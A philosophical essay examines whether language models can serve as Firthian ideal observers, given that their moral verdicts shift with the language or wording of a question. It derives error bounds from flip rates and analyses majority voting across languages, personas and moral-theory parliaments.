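The idea of an ideal observer goes back to Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith in the 18th century. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gave it its best-known modern form. On this view, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth describes the observer in psychological terms, because the definition would be circular if it described the observer as good at telling right from wrong. According to Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, the observer is omniscient, "omnipercipient", disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human.

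Omniscience here means knowing every nonmoral fact. Omnipercipience is the ability to imagine all those facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if perceiving them. Firth included it because moralists have often traced cruelty to a lack of imagination. People who can't imagine a stranger's sorrows as vividly as a brother's tend to treat the stranger worse.

Impartiality has two parts, disinterestedness and dispassion. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, sets out the definition of disinterestedness. It relies on properties that can't be defined without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this", for example being *my* son. A person has a particular interest in something if she wants it, believes it has such a property, and would want it less without that belief. A father has a particular interest if he hopes a candidate will get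 a job because the candidate is his son. An ideal observer's reactions don't depend on interests of this kind.

Consistency could mean reacting to the same act the same way every time, or treating similar acts alike. Variation across languages threatens the first, more basic kind, because a translated dilemma is supposed to describe the same act.

Theories like Firth's hold that acts are right *because* an ideal observer would favor them, as Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, compares moral properties on this view to colors. A tomato is red because of how it looks to normal people in normal light. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, contrasts ideal observer theories with the realist view that acts are right or wrong regardless of anyone's reactions, so that a well-placed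 observer's reactions are only evidence.

No existing chatbot could plausibly fill the first role. If its verdicts made acts wrong, the ultimatum about the paternity test would be wrong when someone asked about it in English but acceptable when they asked in Chinese. Firth's observer is also human in every respect that the list leaves out, and its moral reactions rest on human emotions. A language model probably can't meet that condition, even if its verdicts are consistent.

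A model could still be evidence of how an ideal observer would react. Kawall argues that people can predict the observer's reactions without being omniscient, much as they can predict what a bat will do without echolocation. The theory sets a standard of rightness and doesn't require anyone to imitate the observer when deliberating. A model might therefore fall far short of Firth's description of the observer, which he called "a partial description of God", and still be a reliable guide.

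### The argument from variation

The case against treating a model as an ideal observer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An ideal observer's reaction to an act depends only on the act and the non-moral facts about it.
2. The language in which somebody asks about the act is not one of those facts.
3. The model's verdict on some acts changes when only the language of the question changes.
4. Therefore, the model is not an ideal observer.

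The first premise follows from Firth's list of traits. A translation gives an omniscient observer no new information. It can't make the events more vivid to an observer who already pictures them perfectly, and a harsher-sounding verb won't anger a dispassionate observer.

The third premise is less secure than the published flip rates suggest, because repeating or rewording the question in one language would produce many flips too. But those flips also count against treating the model as an ideal observer, whose reaction wouldn't depend on a random draw or a choice of synonyms. The argument therefore works equally well with "wording" in place of "language", and it doesn't require the two answers to come from the same judge. If all ideal observers would react alike, at most one of two judges who disagree about the same act is ideal.

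The second premise is the most open to challenge. Kawall considers the worry that an ideal observer's view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a distant planet, and dismisses it because nobody has given a reason why it should. There is a reason for a verdict to depend on the language of the question. A question in Hindi is evidence that the asker lives in India, which may affect what will happen if she defies her parents, and a judge with limited information should take that evidence into account.

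But an omniscient observer wouldn't need the clue, because it would already know where she lives. So even if this defense is right, the model isn't an ideal observer, because it lacks relevant facts. Missing facts are a less serious fault than a shifting moral standard, since a longer prompt could supply them.

One way to decide which facts matter is to see which ones change the judge's reaction. Brandt proposed something like this in 1955. He thought an omniscient being could never feel surprise, disappointment or anxiety, so its moral reactions would be unlike a human's. He therefore required the observer to know only the relevant facts, those whose absence could change its reactions. According to Jaśtal, Firth replied that this merely introduces a second, omniscient observer, who knows what the first one ought to know.

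Language models support Firth's point. If a fact is relevant whenever it changes the judge's reaction, then the language of the question is relevant for every model whose verdicts depend on that language. The second premise would then be false for exactly the models the argument is meant to criticize.

A better test would remove the information that the language carries about the user. Researchers could write each dilemma in a bare version that leaves the circumstances open and a full version that describes the legal, financial and family circumstances and says whose standards to apply. The full version would also say that the user is equally fluent in both languages and chose one by tossing a coin, so the choice of language would no longer be evidence about the user's circumstances.

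For each of N dilemmas, let pᵢ be the share of repeated answers that condemn the act. The gap between English and Hindi is then:

gap = (1 / N) Σᵢ | pᵢ(English) − pᵢ(Hindi) |

The researchers would compute this for the bare and full versions, and for two English paraphrases of the full version. Suppose the gap between languages is 0.15 for the bare versions and 0.06 for the full ones, and the gap between paraphrases is 0.05. Most of the original difference would have come from assumptions about the user's circumstances. If the gap stayed at 0.15 for the full versions, the remaining explanations would be a different moral standard, a bad translation or a poor command of Hindi.

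Such a test needs many answers to each question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give an example to follow in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They put each dilemma to each of 22 language models 60 times, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. They counted a flip only when a model's overall preference crossed 50%.

Sauter and Schirmer studied changes to the dilemmas themselves. In some versions they replaced a stranger with a member of the agent's family. In others they spelled out the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, or described the suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

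The researchers treat all of these changes as morally relevant, but only the first would give Firth's observer anything new to consider. Whether the victim is the agent's own child is a fact about the case, and, as Kawall notes, an impartial observer could approve of people who favor those they love. The other versions were meant to keep the outcomes the same, and an observer who had already pictured the screams wouldn't change its verdict after reading about them. A model can therefore fail the standard within a single language, just because a prompt emphasizes one fact more than another.

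### How much error a flip rate implies

We can't criticize a model much for not being an ideal observer, since nobody is one. More usefully, a flip rate can also give a minimum for how often the model is wrong.

Suppose that each yes-or-no question has one right answer, whatever language somebody asks it in. Whenever the model's English and Arabic verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Let f be the flip rate between the two languages and b the share of questions that the model gets wrong in both. Each flip adds one error to the total, and each question it gets wrong in both languages adds two:

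error rate in English + error rate in Arabic = f + 2b

average error rate = f / 2 + b ≥ f / 2

A flip rate of 20% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 10%. Nobody needs to know which verdicts are right to work this out. Here is an invented model's record on 100 questions:

| | Right in Arabic | Wrong in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 65 | 12 |
| Wrong in English | 8 | 15 |

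The verdict flips between English and Arabic on 20 questions. The model makes 23 errors in English and 27 in Arabic, so its average error rate is 25%. The flips account for 10 percentage points of that rate, and the questions it gets wrong in both languages account for the other 15.

Someone who knew only the flip rate could conclude that the average error rate was at least 10%, but not which language was worse. The 20 guaranteed errors could all be in one language. The average could also be as high as 90%, if the model were wrong in both languages on all 80 questions where its verdicts agreed.

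A bilingual user could ask every question in both languages and treat a conflict as a warning. With the model in the table, this would expose 20 of the 50 errors. It would miss the other 30 because the verdicts in the two languages agreed.

The formula works only for a flip rate between two conditions. Two question languages and two reasoning languages make four conditions, and a researcher might count every question on which the four verdicts aren't all the same. If that happened on 40% of questions, only one of the four verdicts might be wrong each time, so the average error rate would be guaranteed to be at least 10%, not 20%.

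Farid and colleagues found that 21% of verdicts flipped between English and Chinese, which implies an average error rate of at least 10.5% across the two languages. The flip rate between English and Spanish was 18%, which implies an average error rate of at least 9%. In Li and colleagues' study, about 21% of verdicts on the Reddit posts flipped when the question and the reasoning both changed language, so the minimum is again about 10.5%.

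Language may not cause all these errors, since some verdicts would change if the same question were asked again. Averaging over many repetitions can remove most of this chance variation. Suppose a model condemns an act in a share s₁ of its English answers and a share s₂ of its Arabic ones. Its error rates on that question differ by |s₁ − s₂|, so their sum is at least that much and their average at least half of it. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested differed between languages by an average of 0.07 per case in free sentences and 0.10 with written-out propositions. These differences guarantee an average error rate of only 3.5% to 5%, and flawed translations may account for part of it.

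Whether this variation matters depends on how the model is used. Kawall requires only that moral judgments be reliable, not certain, and a human adviser who erred one time in 20 would be doing well. But these figures are minimums, and averages over sets that include easy cases. People are more likely to ask for advice about hard cases, where verdicts may vary more.

### Whether both verdicts could be right

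A relativist can deny that a flip implies an error, since the strict verdict may be right for one community and the lenient verdict for another. Adam Smith held a similar view about manners. He thought that each nation's manners generally suit its situation, and Ben-Moshe cites his remark that a degree of politeness that Russians would admire would seem barbarous at the French court.

It matters whose community counts. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman quotes an example from Brandt, the principle that an act is wrong for someone if the moral principles of that person's society imply that it is. Harman finds this implausible and doubts that it is even a form of relativism. In any case, the principle wouldn't justify a verdict that changes with the language of the question. The parents who demanded the paternity test belong to the same society whoever asks about them. If a translation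 makes them seem Chinese, it has changed the facts of the case.

Another kind of relativism makes the truth of a moral verdict depend on the judge's community. Jaśtal defines metaethical relativism as the view that opposite judgments of the same act can sometimes be equally well justified, and so equally true. Firth meant to exclude this view. Campbell explains that Firth called his theory absolutist because its definition of moral terms contains no words whose meaning varies with the speaker. If that definition is correct, an English speaker and a Chinese speaker who ask whether the ultimatum was wrong are asking the same question. A relativist could reply that they are asking different questions and that the model gives each of them the right answer.

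This reply works only if the verdicts follow the values of each language's speakers, and researchers have found little sign that they do. A language also doesn't reliably identify a community, since several countries may share it. And when two samples of the same prompt disagree, the reply can't justify both answers, because they concern the same community.

Relativism also doesn't remove the error bound once a prompt specifies which community's standards apply. Suppose a researcher tells the model that everyone involved is Egyptian and asks whether the act is wrong by the standards most Egyptians accept. Even a relativist should agree that this question has at most one right answer. If the model's verdicts differ between the English and Arabic versions of the prompt, at least one verdict is mistaken.

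Ben-Moshe's interpretation of Smith, in which impartiality develops in two stages, limits how much local standards can excuse. First, a society's own impartial spectator corrects for ignorance and self-interest but may keep the society's prejudices. Among slaveholders, for example, it might consider only slaveholders' interests. Then a universal spectator considers everyone the act affects, and can therefore judge the society's standards. Communities could still have their own rules about politeness or thrift, but no community could make slavery acceptable.

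A model could follow this pattern by adapting to local custom on manners and holding firm on serious wrongs. In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' verdicts changed least on clear violations and most on acceptable acts. But this is weak evidence that the models draw Smith's distinction, because any judge is likely to be steadier on easy questions.

### Whether ideal observers would agree

Firth's theory has trouble with disagreement even without relativism about communities. According to Jaśtal, Brandt thought that removing speaker-dependent words from the definition wouldn't always prevent relativism. Two people can agree on which features of a case matter and still reach opposite verdicts, with neither able to show that the other has made a mistake. If this could happen to two ideal observers, full information and impartiality would not settle their disagreement.

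Under Firth's definition, an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would condemn it and right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so an act they disagree about is neither. A model that called such an act wrong in English and right in Arabic would be mistaken both times. If the question were only whether the act was wrong, the correct answer would be no, and the error bound would still hold.

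The difficulty comes from the requirement that the observer be otherwise human. Jaśtal notes that supporters of the theory take a normal human being to be the same in every period and culture, so they in effect assume that anyone who met the conditions would react identically. This isn't obviously true. An observer who grew up in Cairo and one who grew up in Chicago might know all the same facts and have nothing at stake, but still differ in how strongly a parent's wishes move them.

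Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports that Thomas Carson's version of the theory allows ideal observers to disagree, but that Taliaferro's own earlier work found no reason to expect that they would. On Carson's version, as Ben-Moshe describes it, if ideal observers would agree on some issues but not others, the truth lies between complete objectivism and complete relativism. A model's changes of verdict on issues where ideal observers would disagree might then not be errors.

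The test with full and bare dilemmas would provide a little evidence on this question. If a model's English and Hindi verdicts converged as the prompts became more detailed, that would fit the hope that better information produces agreement. If they didn't converge, the cause might be a real moral disagreement between the texts the model learned from in each language, or it might be a limitation of the model. The result therefore wouldn't show that two ideal observers would disagree.

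### Many perspectives in one model

A model's changeability could also seem to be an advantage. An ideal observer has to imagine the experiences of everyone involved in a case, and a model that can answer as a mother, as her estranged son and as the son's wife may do this better than a judge with one fixed outlook. Smith's account gives this idea some support because, as Ben-Moshe explains, its fullest kind of sympathy involves imagining how another person feels in her situation, not just how we would feel in it.

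Campbell describes an objection to this ideal from Connie Rosati (1995). Rosati argues that a person always occupies a particular psychological perspective, and that there is no good reason to think any single privileged perspective would let someone accurately assess the value of experiences that other people have from theirs. David Sobel (1994) raised similar concerns. For example, a nun may value her life partly because no other life attracts her, and an adviser who also felt the appeal of every other life would not experience hers as she does.

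A model can play each character in a separate conversation, with no memory of one affecting the next, but somebody still has to compare the two sides to judge a quarrel. Suppose the model plays a mother and rates her son's absence from a funeral 5 out of 5 for seriousness, then plays the son and rates her reproaches 4. Neither role provides a way to tell whether the absence was worse than the reproaches or the mother just rates everything higher than her son does.

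The comparison has to come from somewhere else, probably from the default assistant in a third conversation, after it has read both accounts. The role-play would give the assistant more to consider, but the verdict would still depend on the assistant's own standard, which might again vary with the language.

Liu and colleagues' results show that an outside verdict can differ from the midpoint between the parties' verdicts. On their scale of blame, the midpoint between GPT-4o's average ratings as a post's author and as the author's opponent was 2.56, but its average with no persona was 2.86. A reader could not tell from the two partisan ratings which of these figures is fairer. Smith thought that comparing the two sides required a third person with no particular connection to either.

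Campbell avoids the problem by denying that the observer needs to occupy other people's perspectives. In one example, a friend who loathes beetroot chips buys some for Campbell because he knows that Campbell likes them. The friend cares about Campbell and doesn't need to imagine enjoying the chips. Similarly, Campbell's ideal observer needs to know how much each experience affects each person's welfare, and to care impartially about everyone's. Firth had left love and compassion off his list of the observer's traits because he thought their value to a judge comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

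If Campbell is right, a model that had learned enough about people's lives wouldn't need to play them. But Campbell's account depends on facts about welfare that a completed neuroscience might one day supply, while a language model learns mainly from what people have written. People describe their experiences from their own perspectives, so the problem of putting those experiences on a common scale returns. A model that portrays everyone convincingly also isn't necessarily impartial between them. Campbell points out that imagination doesn't guarantee concern for others, since it could help a vindictive observer work out how to hurt people.

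Even if a model took in every perspective and reflected at length, there may be no single outlook of its own for it to reach. Carlsmith gives reasons for this doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This being can't explain the attraction, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether it has seen something precious that he can't, or has lost touch with what he cares about, and finds no obvious way to tell.

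Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterward. So the idealized altruist's values depend on whether the idealization includes reading the novel, and on this view no independent truth about value can settle whether it should.

For a model, the reasoning language could make the same kind of difference. Suppose a model reflects on duties to parents for a thousand pages in English and a thousand pages in Chinese, and reaches different conclusions without making a mistake of fact or logic in either language. Judged from either conclusion, the other line of reflection could look distorted. A language model's weights contain no list of moral verdicts that could be used to check the conclusions. Carlsmith's imaginary robot would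 be an easier case because its goal is written in a particular place in its program, so its designers could read the goal and check that reflection had preserved it.

Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give their various hypothetical selves. A realist would disagree and say that the better line of reflection is the one that leads to the moral truth. The model's conclusions would then be evidence of that truth, and if its English and Chinese conclusions contradicted each other, at least one would be false.

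### Whether steady verdicts are the right test

The argument from variation and the error bound are both based on measuring verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers rely too heavily on verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as human judgments. Only 33 collected reasons, and 23 examined whether models could identify or weigh the morally relevant features of a case.

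Snoswell and colleagues also argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because reasonable people can disagree about them. If so, the error bound doesn't apply to those questions. A model could give one reasonable verdict in English and another in Arabic without being wrong about the act. This would still be somewhat unfair, because two users with the same problem would get different advice for a reason unrelated to it. Snoswell and colleagues still recommend measuring consistency, along with whether a verdict is reasonable.

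A model can give consistent verdicts without judging well. If it ruled against the poster in every Reddit case Li and colleagues used, it would have a flip rate of zero between any two languages and would agree with the forum more than half the time. A good judge should change its verdict when an important fact changes, but not when only the language does.

Sauter and Schirmer's results show that models can respond to facts differently from people. In their survey of 132 people, replacing a stranger with a family member had the largest effect, 12.2 percentage points, and spelling out the consequences had the smallest, 8.3 points. Most of the models responded more to spelling out the consequences than to any other change. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive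 to these changes than the companies' older ones. Lower sensitivity is an improvement where the change only affected emphasis, but perhaps not where it put somebody's child in danger.

Some variation also reflects a skill. Snoswell and colleagues want models to be steerable, meaning that a user or developer can direct them to a different ethical framework, but only 13 of the papers tested this. A teacher who asks for a utilitarian and a Kantian verdict on the same lie wants two different answers. But a user who switches from English to Arabic hasn't asked for a different framework, so it is a mistake for the model to apply one.

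Taliaferro describes a moderate version of ideal observer theory that may suit an AI adviser better than Firth's. It treats the observer's position as the goal of moral inquiry, rather than defining rightness by the observer's reactions. People approach that position by becoming more impartial, learning the relevant facts and coming to appreciate how everyone involved feels. A model could help them do this even if its own verdicts were inconsistent, for example by mentioning something a user has overlooked.

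Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. In the paternity case, a model could ask what the parents would expect in return for their money and whether the couple could manage without it. If it asked the same questions in English and Chinese, it would need to guess less about the circumstances from the language.

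## Whether pooling one model's verdicts makes a better judge

A user who asks a model the same question in English and Arabic can treat conflicting answers as a warning, but the conflict doesn't show which verdict to accept. With three or more languages, the user could go with the majority. A developer could automate this by translating each question into several languages, or putting it to several personas, and returning the most common verdict. Voting may correct mistakes that differ from language to language, but it won't correct mistakes the model makes in all of them.

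### The jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct whatever the group decides. Each member has the same probability p of being right, which is more than half, and the members' chances of being right are independent of one another. For an odd number of members n, the majority is right with probability

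P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. As n grows, this probability rises toward 1. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and seven such judges do so 96.7% of the time. But if each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

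Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Jurors who vote in secret can't influence each other, but the same lying witness can mislead them all. Similarly, in separate conversations with a model, the Arabic answer can't affect the English one, but both come from the same weights and the same account of the facts, so they can share errors.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all see the same hair. The chance of a correct majority can at best approach the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, however large the jury. Suppose that in 15% of Reddit disputes the poster leaves out something so important that even an ideal reader would reach the wrong verdict. A majority vote over any number of languages would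 then be right at most about 85% of the time.

A model may also be right about most questions but usually wrong about a particular kind. Suppose that in every language it is right 90% of the time on easy questions, which make up 80% of the total, and 30% of the time on hard ones. Even if its errors are independent within each kind of question, extra votes eventually do harm:

| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Unlimited |
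|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on easy questions | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Right on hard questions | 30.0% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Right overall | 78.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 80.0% |

After five votes, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones. Even the best overall figure would be a bad guide for users who mostly ask hard questions.

### How many judges six languages are worth

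The effective number of judges is how many independent opinions a set of correlated opinions is worth. If n judges' errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent judges, it would be σ² / n. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

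With six languages and an illustrative ρ of 0.56, the effective number of judges is 6 / 3.8, or about 1.6. Adding more languages would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.8.

The value of 0.56 comes from a correlation between judgment profiles in Huang and colleagues' study. It measures how similar the judgments are, not the errors, and judgments in two languages can be similar because both are usually right. To measure ρ, researchers would need cases with agreed answers, so they could mark each verdict right or wrong and check how often the model goes wrong on the same cases in different languages. This is possible for clear violations, but contested cases, where a second opinion would be most useful, have no agreed answers.

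Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected less than once. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

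One model's answers are likely to have even more errors in common. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product data for online shops. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel did better than any single judge, but it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new prompt helped much less than adding a new model family. Assigning a persona also changes the prompt, so a panel of personas may have the same weakness.

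Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, sampled the same models repeatedly on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated a latent correlation, r, between the hidden scores that their statistical model assumes behind each vote. It differs from ρ, so it can't go into the formula for the effective number. Between repeated samples from one model, its median was 1.00 and its mean was 0.84, and a majority vote over three samples gave almost no improvement. If every judge is right with probability p, then even an unlimited number of votes leaves an error rate of

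Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √r )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, an r of 0.84 leaves an error rate of about 18%. Translating the question should vary the answers more than resampling does, but how much of that variation is independent error is an open question.

The formula for the effective number also assumes that all the judges' errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. If a model is much less accurate in Hindi than in English, the result is only approximate.

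### Pooling one person's estimates

Psychologists have tested whether averaging two guesses from the same person is more accurate than taking the first. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. When the second guess came immediately, the average had a squared error 8% lower than the first guess. When it came three weeks later, the reduction was 18%. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 students and found reductions of 8% for immediate second guesses and 10% for delayed ones, so waiting added almost nothing.

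Averaging works best when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100, guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, which is closer than either. Guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) looked for a way to make a person's first and second estimates differ more. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events and then to estimate each date again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for students who were just asked to try again, and by 4.1 points for those told to assume that their first estimate was wrong and think about why. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

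White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Students who answered again without them repeated their first answer 20% of the time, which pulled the original measure of improvement toward zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared the typical error before and after averaging, it fell by 5.1 years in both groups. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, agreed that averaging helps but replied that reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact, so a measure may reasonably count it.

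In another test, Herzog and Hertwig found gains of a similar size when people predicted a Swiss election first from their own perspective and then from that of someone unlike them. Taking the second perspective resembles assigning a model a persona. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the estimates share. Every group of personas in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* made GPT-4o harsher toward a post's author, so the average of their verdicts would be harsher too.

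The comparison with people is also limited because two yes-or-no verdicts can't fall on opposite sides of the truth, so a developer would have to average ratings or probabilities for errors to offset each other. How the model is asked matters too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) asked models for five estimates in one reply, where each estimate can depend on the earlier ones, and found that this did not consistently remove bias.

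### The right answer may be there without winning the vote

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, tested multilingual voting on difficult science questions with known answers. They put human translations of the questions to three models, all now old, and compared answers in four languages with four answers in English. These are the average percentages for randomly chosen sets of four:

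| | At least one right: English | At least one right: four languages | Majority vote: English | Majority vote: four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.9 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 74.3 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 60.0 |

Asking in four languages was more likely to produce at least one right answer than asking four times in English, but a vote over the four languages was slightly less accurate than a vote over the four English answers. Voting across the four languages still raised Qwen's accuracy to 51.7%, from an average of 41.5% in a single language.

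The share of questions with at least one right answer is an upper limit on the accuracy of choosing among the answers, and only someone who already knew which were right could reach it. The share can also be high by chance. The science questions have four options, so four independent random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time. The problem is worse for yes-or-no moral questions, because whenever the answers in two languages differ, one of them must be right. A model that tossed a coin in each of six languages would give the right verdict at least once on 98% of questions.

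Gao and colleagues found that voting got worse as they added languages, because the right answer often appeared in only a few languages and lost the vote. Asking the model to choose among its own answers usually worked even worse. Qwen chose the English answer 42% of the time when that answer was right and 39% when it was wrong. For Thai, the figures were 7% and 6%. Qwen's choice seems to have depended more on the language than on whether the answer was correct.

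Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A similar test for moral questions could start with cases on which people from many countries agree. Researchers would compare a vote across several languages with two votes of the same size in English, one from repeating the same question and one from paraphrasing it. Without those comparisons, they could mistake an improvement from asking more often for a benefit of using more languages.

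### Consistent members, inconsistent majority

Even if every member of a panel is consistent, the majority may not be. Suppose a model plays a lawyer, a grandmother and a therapist, who all agree that the parents' ultimatum about the paternity test was wrong if, and only if, two things are true. It must have put the young woman under pressure, and it must be wrong to pressure someone in her situation. Here is how they might vote:

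| | It put her under pressure | Pressuring her is wrong | The ultimatum was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grandmother | Yes | No | No |
| Therapist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each persona's three answers are consistent, but taking the majority answer to each question means accepting both conditions and rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It matters here because Firth's ideal observer has to be consistent, and a developer might pool verdicts to get a more consistent judge.

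The developer could avoid the contradiction by having the personas vote only on the two conditions and deriving the verdict from the results. The panel would then condemn the ultimatum, even though two of the three personas excuse it. If the personas voted only on the verdict, the panel would excuse the ultimatum but have no agreed reason to give the user. The verdict therefore depends on the voting procedure, even when each persona's judgments stay the same.

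Pooling can also hide inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models' choices between moral principles were transitive. For example, a model that puts fairness above loyalty and loyalty above authority should also put fairness above authority. For each pair of principles, the researchers averaged a model's choices over six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. Four of the five models then appeared to have a stable, transitive ranking, but only because of the averaging. A user who asks about a particular case gets one of the separate answers, not the average, so the advice may still be inconsistent.

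### Who gets a vote

The jury theorem treats disagreement as error because it assumes that one option is objectively correct. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes this as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Even if moral questions have correct answers, a persona's verdicts may reflect the character being played instead. A model that plays a strict headmaster well will give strict verdicts whether or not they are right. A vote among personas with different values is therefore more like a compromise than a set of repeated measurements.

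The outcome of a compromise depends on who takes part. If three strict personas and two lenient ones judge a lie, the panel condemns it. If the developer adds two more lenient personas, the panel excuses it. The developer must also decide which outlooks to leave out. Most people would not give a vote to a persona that thinks only men's interests count, but excluding it is already a moral judgment.

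Choosing languages raises the same problem. The six languages Huang and colleagues used include French and Korean but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. One vote per language would give Korean as much influence as Chinese, while weighting by the number of speakers would let a few large languages dominate. Neither method would reliably represent the speakers, because models' verdicts in a language show little sign of following its speakers' values.

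Weighting languages by accuracy requires someone to decide which answers are accurate, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Favoring languages whose errors are independent could give more weight to languages the model understands poorly. If a model understood so little Hindi that it guessed at random, its errors in Hindi would be unrelated to its errors in other languages. Adding Hindi would then increase the effective number of judges but could make the panel worse.

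### A parliament of moral theories

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's moral parliament (2021) makes the choice of members and weights explicit. Each delegate represents a moral theory, and each theory's influence is proportional to the probability that the parliament's user assigns to its being true. The delegates negotiate before they vote, so they have a reason to propose options that others can accept.

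Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an automated version with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer, and the others revise it in turn to suit their own theories. Every delegate then scores each revised answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total wins:

S(A) = Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼ(A)

Here wⱼ is the weight of theory j and sⱼ(A) is its score for answer A. The researchers' own example scores show how much depends on the weights. On whether a starving person may steal food, they gave these scores to two opposing answers:

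| | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Total, equal weights | Total, 60% utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing is permissible | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Stealing is wrong | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, the parliament condemns the theft. If utilitarianism has 60% of the weight and the other two theories have 20% each, the parliament permits it. People can inspect the weights, but someone still has to choose them.

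Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step, using early versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. They showed each model 40 examples with scores chosen by people, then had it score 20 new answers separately for each theory. The total squared error was 35% lower for Claude, 72% for Bard and 64% for ChatGPT than for versions that gave one score for all three theories.

The comparison strongly favored separate scores. For the answer that even harmless lies are wrong, the target scores were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best single score for all three, 0.63, would leave a total squared error of 0.45. The result shows that the models could distinguish the theories to some extent, but not that a parliament reaches better verdicts.

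Ouwerx and colleagues also report Newberry and Ord's point that a parliament's recommendations can be intransitive. It might recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Deciding many questions together reduces the problem but makes the debate harder to manage.

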